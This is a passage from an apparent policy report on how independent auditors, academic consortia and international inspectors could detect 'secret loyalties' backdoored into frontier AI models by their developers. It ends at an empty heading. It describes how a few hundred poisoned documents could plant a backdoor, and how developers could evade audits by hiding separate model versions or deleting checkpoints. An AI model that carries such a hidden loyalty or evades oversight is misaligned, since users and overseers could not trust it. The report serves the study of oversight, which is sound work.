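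Brundage and colleagues propose rules that cover more of these pressures. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when moving from companies to audit work or back. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

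Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluation groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and properly disclose conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The signers also want each company to admit several groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. A second group would make it harder for a developer to punish the first for an unfavorable report.

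### Clients, donors, levies and taxes

The main advantage of having the client pay the auditor is that the fee can grow with the amount of work. But the same arrangement failed at Enron and in Gujarat, and the credit-rating agencies had the same problem. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI could repeat the mistakes of the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

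Donations avoid that, but they depend on what donors care about and for how long. An auditor can also become as reluctant to offend a large donor as it would be to offend a large client. This money can be concentrated. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Donors can pay for a few excellent investigations but are unlikely to pay for a permanent audit of every frontier developer.

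An industry levy would collect money from all developers and let someone else spend it. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

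A fund that developers set up voluntarily would be quick to start, but they could leave it and would have a say in its rules. The fee that supports the PCAOB is a better model because listed companies have to pay it. An AI levy would need the same legal force, and developers should have no vote on who receives the money.

An auditor funded by taxes does not depend on the companies for money, but the government gains a way to punish it, which matters if the government is suspected of wrongdoing. For an audit of a company's leaders, a compulsory levy seems the best of these arrangements, as long as a body independent of both the companies and the executive branch distributes the money.

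### The rules now in law or on offer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first such law in the nation.

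Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors. A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must manage its conflicts of interest, stay free of the company's control and report every year on relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing auditors that takes into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor record-keeping.

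These rules prohibit the crudest way to buy a favourable report. But the company can still choose its auditor and decline to rehire it, so an auditor that wants repeat business is under pressure to please the company. SB 813 also doesn't require audits, so leaders who had planted a secret loyalty in their company's model could decide not to have one.

The first draft of the law would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if a private body had certified their model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and doesn't settle the case. That was a good change because the protections in the earlier drafts, while giving developers a stronger reason to seek an audit, would also have given them a stronger reason to seek a lenient one.

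SB 813 doesn't mention secret loyalties. It defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Another California law makes large frontier developers publish a framework describing their approach to safety. An auditor could probably look for secret loyalties if a developer had promised in its framework to prevent them, but the developer writes the framework and may not include that promise.

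The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers of the most capable models to appoint independent external evaluators. A developer can go without them if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify how much. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a model loyal to a hidden beneficiary might involve either, but it doesn't address that kind of loyalty specifically.

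The White House Accord leaves the choice of outside auditor, and presumably the bill, with the developers.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor | Secret loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company, at market rates | The company can hire another; the state can end a designation | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Presumably the company | The company | Not named; loss of control and manipulation come closest |
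| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company | Not named |
| Gujarat since 2015, for comparison | Software run by the regulator | The plant, at a fixed cost | The regulator | Not applicable |

California and Congress may adopt stronger rules. Newsom asked experts to advise by November 2026 on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems and define what counts as an adequate audit. In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote on the bill.

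Compulsory audits would stop a guilty company from opting out, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Gujarat's plants had been doing the minimum since their compulsory audits began in 1996, and the audits became much more honest only when the plants could no longer choose their auditors.

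## University researchers and academic consortia

Universities don't depend on audit fees, so an academic who angers a developer has no audit contract to lose. Tenure also protects professors' salaries, because a university can dismiss tenured staff only for serious cause. Academics build their careers by publishing, and the first group to prove that a frontier model had a secret loyalty would become famous, so they have a strong reason to report one.

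Academics could also be tempted to make false accusations. The usual protection is replication, in which researchers publish their methods and rivals at other universities repeat the work. No developer is the client of all those groups, so ending its relationship with one wouldn't silence the rest. Anyone could query Grok, and outsiders confirmed within days that it consulted Musk's views. Cryptographers once found a weakness in an American government standard by studying its published specification. A training pipeline, however, is private, and academics who need the developer's consent to see it may lose much of the independence that tenure gives them.

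### Meta's 2020 election study

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, approached 17 American academics about studying its platforms' effects during that year's presidential election, according to DataEthics.eu. In the experiments, some users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and read emails, drafts and governing documents.

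In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that the academics controlled the research design, made the final decisions on methods and decided how to interpret the results. They took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the study. Meta could veto work that endangered users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. It also refused to let the academics invent and test new features.

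Meta kept the raw data. The academics could have seen it by becoming temporary employees, but they declined in order to stay independent. They checked the analysis code instead, and sometimes watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He still concluded in the journal *Science* that "independence by permission is not independent at all", as Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports. He objected to the power Meta held, whether or not the company abused it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he and several of the researchers said Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and hadn't tried to influence the research.

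Some of what Wagner saw would be more worrying in an audit. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team of academics asked for data on who followed whom and understood that they couldn't have it. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would depend even more on what staff volunteered.

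Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first. They expected these experiments to show the smallest effects, but the recommendation could have been innocent, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that its platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. A developer could similarly advertise an audit of one stage of training as proof that the whole model was clean.

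Tech Policy Press describes a later dispute over the emergency "break glass" measures that Meta used around the election to change what circulated on its platforms. A letter in *Science* questioned the study's findings because Meta had been altering the system while the academics measured it. An AI auditor can reduce this problem by recording the model's digital fingerprint and system prompt at the start of the audit and checking them again at the end.

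### The missing half of Facebook's users

Academics can also do careful work on data that a company has prepared badly. Social Science One, a research group co-chaired by Gary King of Harvard, gave academics a Facebook dataset showing how people viewed and shared links. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American data was wrong. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) explains that the data included only people who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings, about half of American users. King said that dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

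Facebook had already told the researchers about a different gap, the omission of links with fewer than 100 public shares. *Addendum to: Research note* (2022) reports that one team had published an estimate of the resulting bias only weeks before the larger error came to light. The researchers could correct for the omission because they knew about it, but peer review was unlikely to reveal the larger error, since reviewers normally see a paper's analysis and not the company's database.

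Facebook called the omission accidental and apologised, and there's no evidence that it was deliberate. Cody Buntain, one of the researchers, told The New York Times that they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data."

An auditor of training data can use training logs, which record how much text the model processed, to check whether the dataset it received is the right size. This would reveal that half the data was missing, but probably not that a few hundred poisoned documents had been removed. Detecting that would require the developer to have hashed every data file during training and stored the hashes where its own staff couldn't change them.

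### Grants, credits and jobs

Academics don't need audit fees, but many have other ties to technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. This is a minimum, because it relies mainly on funding that researchers chose to acknowledge. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers, so most academic AI research doesn't depend directly on company grants.

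Shared authorship is more common. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of papers on language technology in 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. Their count doesn't separate professors who hold joint posts from company employees who write with academics. They recommend a mandatory declaration of interests, which the field's main association did not require.

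Declarations of competing interests may not be enough. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked at 295 papers in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. Of the papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had one that the journal's rules would have covered.

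The study found these ties less often in research on how platforms work than in research on how users share misinformation. That pattern would suit the companies, but the study can't show that the ties changed any result. Social media research is a useful comparison because academics in that field also need company data.

In the same figures, only 21% of the individual authors had a tie, so excluding people with conflicts would leave most of the field available. But authors with six or more of these papers almost always had one. A university would naturally put these famous experts in charge of an audit, so it should check them most carefully.

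Developers also give academics computing credits and free products. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists free access to a service worth $200 a month, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab*. Few professors would conceal a secret loyalty in a model to save $200 a month, but a laboratory that runs all its experiments on donated credits would lose much more if the developer withdrew its support.

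Job prospects can also create a conflict of interest. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A doctoral student who reads OpenAI's training logs for an audit may hope to work there in a year, and so may worry more about offending the company than a tenured professor would.

### Computing power, time and security

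Even academics with no conflicts of interest may lack the equipment to audit a frontier model. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic AI researchers, found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for days at a time. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, add that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so the figures are approximate. But four GPUs would probably be too few to run a frontier model, let alone retrain it to expose hidden behaviour.

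Public computing centres could ease the shortage of chips. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power, supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But a developer is unlikely to put its most valuable weights on a computer that hundreds of other teams use, and the arrangement would depend on federal money.

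Academics also have little spare time, because they teach and write grant applications, most of which fail. The share of applications the foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025, according to Allen and Taufer. The Meta study was due in the summer of 2021 but only began to appear two years later. An AI developer could have replaced its model several times by then. Findings that late would still help identify who planted a loyalty in the model, but they wouldn't stop its release.

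Universities are also open places, with visiting scholars, shared networks and high student turnover. An intelligence service that wanted a developer's weights might find a campus easier to enter than the developer's offices. A developer that refuses to send its weights to a computer science department may therefore have a legitimate security reason, even if it also has something to hide.

### Safe harbours and rights of access

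Testing a released model without the developer's help can be legally risky. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, warns that leading developers' terms of service prohibit some safety research, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers who try could lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith.

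HackerOne, a security company, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls.

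Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Only researchers who could show that they had followed disclosed rules would be protected. Developers could put these protections, and a promise not to retaliate, into contracts before any law required them.

These proposals would make black-box testing safer, but none would require developers to hand over weights or training data. The earlier illustrative calculation shows how much this limits academics. Suppose a university group is as skilled and honest as the independent auditor in that example, but has only a 0.1 chance of seeing the decisive evidence because that evidence is in the training records. A clean report from the group would lower suspicion from 5% to 4.8%, about as much as a clean report from the auditor who depended on the suspect.

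A legal right of access would help more. *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, a 2025 paper, proposes mandatory data access that builds on the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks. With such a right, the Meta academics would have depended less on the company's goodwill. But the Act covers online platforms and search engines, so a general right to inspect AI training data and weights would probably need new legislation.

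*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) tries to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice leaves undefined. It proposes several levels of access for outside evaluators, who currently get limited model access, information and time. Deeper access to the model would also help anyone checking whether it is loyal to a particular person or group. However, to find out whom the model favors, an auditor also needs to know who wrote the training examples, which isn't necessary when testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

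OpenAI's November pilots show that a developer can share some of these records when it wants to, but none of the four assessors is a university.

### What a consortium would need

As of early December 2026, no academic consortium had publicly announced an audit of a frontier developer's training pipeline. The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluators together, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as an industry group, and its chair works at Transluce. Universities that wanted to conduct these audits together would have to form a new consortium.

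University researchers would need a secure site, at the developer's offices or on neutral ground. The weights and training data would stay on computers with no internet connection, and researchers would bring in their own code and take out only results that someone had checked. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also suggests dividing duties so that no single outsider has too much access. The researchers should extract the data themselves, to avoid repeating Social Science One's mistake. Whoever checks what leaves the site shouldn't work for the developer, because the developer could use the security check to censor the findings.

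The site would need permanent engineers and investigators, because professors don't have time to run an audit alongside their teaching. The permanent staff could bring in university specialists for particular questions, such as whether an odd pattern in the weights means anything. Several universities would have to share the cost, preferably with money from a compulsory levy on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could also pay for a consortium. Money from several independent sources would be safer, because a single clearinghouse could cut off a group whose findings it disliked.

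The conflict-of-interest rules could start with the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that evaluation organisations shouldn't belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them or accept rewards that depend on what the evaluations find. A university would also need rules for individuals, covering grants, credits, joint posts and job offers over perhaps the past five years. Somebody should check what people disclose against funding records that aren't public. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public sources, the public sources showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors. Students should have to follow the same rules and wait before taking a job at the developer.

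The consortium and the developer should agree on publication before anyone sees the evidence. Their contract would set a date for a first report, list the few kinds of material the developer could remove, and guarantee publication whatever the result. Waiting for a journal would take too long, so peer review could follow the first report. The academics in the Meta study registered their plans in advance, but an auditor that did this publicly with its tests would help a guilty developer prepare for them. The auditor could instead leave a sealed copy of the tests with an outside party and release it with the findings.

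Members who disagree with the main report should be free to publish their own conclusions, or the consortium would lose the advantage of having several groups. It should also appoint an observer like Wagner, with access to the meetings and emails and the right to publish an account of what the developer refused to show.

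## International and multi-stakeholder bodies

People who call for an international auditor of AI can mean any of three kinds of organisation. In a network of national institutes, government bodies compare methods and sometimes run tests together, but each answers to its own government. A treaty body employs its own inspectors, and the states that sign the treaty agree to let them in. A multi-stakeholder body puts companies, states, researchers and civil-society groups on one board, which governs by rules they accept. At the end of 2026, frontier AI has a network of institutes but no treaty body, and no multi-stakeholder body audits developers.

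### The network of government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and the UK became its coordinator.

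The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later test and notes that the United States did not take part in the third.

That test shows how far the exercises are from an audit. The institutes gave two models tasks such as retrieving a stranger's chat history, and two other models and human annotators judged whether the agents behaved safely. Nobody was looking for a hidden loyalty. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that the main focus was improving testing methods, not the results. They call the models A, B, C and D, so a reader can't tell which company's model failed.

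Some member institutes may also be unable to check the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves, whereas Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the tests. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. An institute that only supplies questions and translations would struggle to repeat a test if it doubted the result.

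The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members still act as national bodies. The American institute, for example, promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

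### The UN panel, the joint statement and the Evaluator Forum

The UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour. The panel assesses existing research and published a preliminary report in July. According to the United Nations, the panel covers only non-military AI and will not set rules or enforce standards.

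In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification". Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch, and the number of countries later rose to nearly 30, according to the Finnish foreign ministry, cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The statement is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States and China did not sign at the launch, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes.

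The AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the AEF-1 standard, is a network of independent evaluation organisations, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Despite its name, it is not a multi-stakeholder body, because states and developers don't govern it. Its members gain access to a company only through their own agreements with that company.

| | Who belongs | What it produces | Can it inspect a developer? |
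|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Government institutes of nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance | No; members have only the access they hold individually |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reports on existing research | No |
| Joint statement of September 2026 | Leaders of nearly 30 countries | Requests to companies and states | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation organisations | A standard and an open letter | No; members negotiate their own access |

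### How inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would personally like a new UN institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, had already called for a system that draws on the same model. The IAEA checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

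Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors check the state's records against their own counts and measurements, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This system can show that material has gone missing. The agency's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

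Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in places it had not declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. It mainly used an electromagnetic method from the 1940s that other countries had long abandoned.

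The agency learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors anywhere. Iraq still resisted, and that June its guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the enrichment equipment.

The earlier inspectors had mostly done the job they were given. The agency could already ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never used this power to look for a secret site and had little information about where one might be.

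### What the Additional Protocol changed

In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing agreements with the agency. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. The agency can then compare entries in the declaration and ask, for example, why a country makes parts for a plant it doesn't have.

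Inspectors can also visit more places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where a few invisible particles can reveal that somebody enriched uranium at the site. A state hiding enrichment would find it very hard to clean a building well enough to pass.

All this depends on states' consent. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but no state has to accept it. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with other governments. A state can also reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran rejected several of the most experienced.

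Limited funding also constrains the agency. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on these checks worldwide, only about twice what UK AISI receives. Member states set the regular budget, and for much of the 1980s and 1990s they refused to let it grow faster than inflation.

Members' interests also affect where inspectors look. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and eventually left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were useful, but governments choose which intelligence they share with the agency.

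The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's biggest exemption is for the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China. These five accept inspections only of civilian sites they have offered. The United States and China also lead the development of frontier AI, so an AI inspection regime that copied the IAEA's rules could exempt the countries where inspectors would have the most to do.

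### An auditor who sees only declared training runs

An AI developer could mislead an auditor much as Iraq misled the IAEA. For example, it could hand over complete records of the training run that produced its public model but never mention a version it trained separately for a government ministry. The auditor could check those records honestly, find nothing wrong, and issue a clean report that was accurate about everything it had seen.

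The Additional Protocol suggests some remedies. Developers could declare all their data centres, chips and contractors as well as their finished models, and auditors could visit at short notice. The compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues recommend would serve the same purpose as the protocol's wider nuclear declarations. A large secret training run also needs a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, which an outsider might notice.

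But the comparison with Iraq fails in several ways. Iraq needed a hidden plant, whereas someone could train a secret loyalty into a model during a declared training run. A few hundred documents may be enough to create a simple backdoor, and they wouldn't noticeably change electricity use. A small extra round of training could be just as hard to detect, so an inspector who found every data centre in the country might still miss the loyalty.

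Nuclear inspectors know what enriched uranium is and can measure it, but AI auditors have no equivalent of wiping surfaces with a cloth to test for traces. A developer can also delete a model checkpoint or copy it abroad in minutes, so 24 hours' notice of an inspection gives it far more opportunity to hide evidence than it gives the operator of a building full of machinery.

The IAEA checks what a state has declared, whereas inspectors of an AI company may be investigating the company's leaders. In that case, the leaders' own government may want the truth and help the inspectors. If the government itself is the suspect, inspectors would depend on it for visas and entry, as they did in Iraq.

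### Rival states on the governing board

The best argument for an international inspectorate is that its members don't trust one another, so their inspectors can check each other's claims without being impartial. Inspectors from an allied country might keep quiet about an AI model's hidden loyalty to the American president, but those from a rival country would be eager to expose it. American inspectors would be just as eager to challenge a false accusation.

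Whether rivalry between members helps depends on the voting rules. It helps if any member can publish a finding alone, but does harm if any member can block publication. Suppose inspectors from two rival states find a loyalty, and each state independently has a 50% chance of being willing to publish the finding. The public then has a 75% chance of hearing about it if either state can publish alone, but a 25% chance if both must agree. If these values replace the auditor's candour in the earlier illustrative calculation, a clean report would lower suspicion from 5% to 3.4% when either state can publish, but only to 4.5% when both must agree.

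No state has a veto on the IAEA's 35-member board, so the board has been less prone to deadlock than one might expect. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Punishment falls to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A published finding from an AI auditor would be very useful even without punishment, because customers could stop using the model without waiting for a vote.

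Getting such a body started would be harder. The United States voted against a UN panel that only writes reports. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would rather see Europe and the United States enforce existing laws. He is probably right about the delay, but existing laws don't give anyone outside a developer's home country the right to inspect training records there.

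### Leaks, spies and a state that refuses

Developers and their governments would worry that an inspector from a rival state might work for its intelligence service and steal a model's weights, which are worth billions of dollars. This fear has a precedent in the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, which a separate commission ran alongside the IAEA. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

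Supporters of inspections can answer part of this objection. Inspectors could work in mixed teams, so that nobody is alone with the evidence. They could work on the developer's premises under the same secure-site rules as a university consortium, and a mixed panel could approve anything they take away. These rules should protect the weights fairly well, because hundreds of gigabytes are too much to memorise.

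Training methods are hard to protect from international inspectors, since an inspector can remember a technique and describe it to a colleague at home in one sentence. The IAEA has an easier problem because it can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium without learning how the centrifuges work, and its agreements let states shield sensitive equipment from view. In a loyalty audit, inspectors may need to examine the code and data that a company most wants to protect.

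Inspectors from rival states seem best suited to narrower checks at first, such as whether a data centre's chips match its declared training runs, or whether the model in use has the same hash as the approved one. These checks don't require inspectors to read the training data, but they also wouldn't detect a secret loyalty planted in the model during a declared run, so someone else would still have to look for that.

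None of these precautions deals with a home government that shuts foreigners out, as the American government did with two Anthropic models in June. Other countries would then have to use their markets as leverage. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries working with California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the joint statement's safety guidelines. A company that wants to sell in thirty countries has a good reason to admit their inspectors, but it can't if its own government forbids it.

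### Who would run a multi-stakeholder auditor

A multi-stakeholder body avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a treaty. Developers could join by contract within months. But they would then help govern their own auditor, so the rules on seats and funding matter more than they would for a treaty body.

The UN panel shows one way to fill seats. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40. No nationality has more than two members, and members must disclose their financial and professional interests. No company or government owns a seat, although some members come from the private sector. But the panel only writes reports, and governments would probably fight harder over seats on a body that could accuse a developer.

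Multi-stakeholder bodies often give each group a fixed share of seats. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss good practice, promised companies and nonprofits equal places on its board. This gave nonprofits a say in the discussion, but Access Now, a digital-rights group, left in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed how the companies behaved.

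Companies can dominate a multi-stakeholder body without a majority. They can send full-time staff to every working group, while a small charity may have one person to cover all of them. If the board decides by consensus, a single developer can block a proposal. Some researchers in the academic seats may depend on industry grants. If the companies pay voluntary fees, they can threaten to leave.

Developers also control the models and the computers. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and asked who designed each test and who controlled the resources it ran on. Evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the result follows partly from how the study defines independence, but it applies to auditors too. Even if civil society held every vote on an audit board, a developer could still refuse to run the audit that the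 board ordered.

Two texts from autumn 2026 suggest that commitments may be weaker when companies help to write them. Only political leaders signed the September statement, which calls for mandatory testing and sufficient access. In November, nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). All the signatories endorsed independent third-party evaluation in general terms, but the developers committed to supporting it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. That would let a developer decide that an audit for secret loyalties wasn't appropriate. The companies may not have caused the softer wording, since the states that signed were also different.

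A better design would let developers advise on security and practical matters but give them no vote on who carries out an audit, what it covers or whether the findings are published. Researchers and civil-society groups would choose their own representatives, and the body would check those representatives' funding. The money would come from a compulsory levy.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable timber, divides its votes equally between economic, social and environmental members, so business can't outvote the other two groups. But equal voting isn't enough to make the certifiers independent, because the forestry companies they inspect still hire and pay them.

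## National-security exemptions and classified audits

A government can weaken an audit without changing the auditor's pay or appointment. It can exempt a model from the audit, decide who may see the evidence, cut findings from the report, or forbid a developer from disclosing that it has received an official order. These steps can protect real secrets, but they can also hide a secret loyalty.

### Models the law leaves out

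Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work. The Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a system sold for both military and civilian use has to comply, and so does a military system that the police start using. A developer could keep the exemption by making a separate version for defence customers. The exemption refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawyers could argue about whether a model trained only for an army is exempt from those rules too.

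The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence. The national-security exemption is broader than the EU's because it can cover systems that also have civilian uses. The condition about democratic institutions might rule out an AI system loyal to a ruling party, but the treaty creates no inspectors to check for one.

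In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for American national-security agencies that only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic said the models refuse less often when handling classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The lower refusal rate is reasonable, since an analyst may need help with a secret report about bombs, and nothing suggests that Claude Gov has a hidden loyalty. But Claude Gov behaves differently from the public Claude, so an audit of the public model would not fully cover it.

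An audit of only the public model would still cover any training it shares with an agency's version. The auditor could find evidence in the public model's records that someone had poisoned the pre-training data before the versions split, but would miss a loyalty added to the agency's version afterwards. The audit report should therefore list any versions the auditor could not examine and the checkpoint at which each one split off. A developer could usually disclose that much without revealing what an agency uses its model for.

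### The White House's unpublished testing framework

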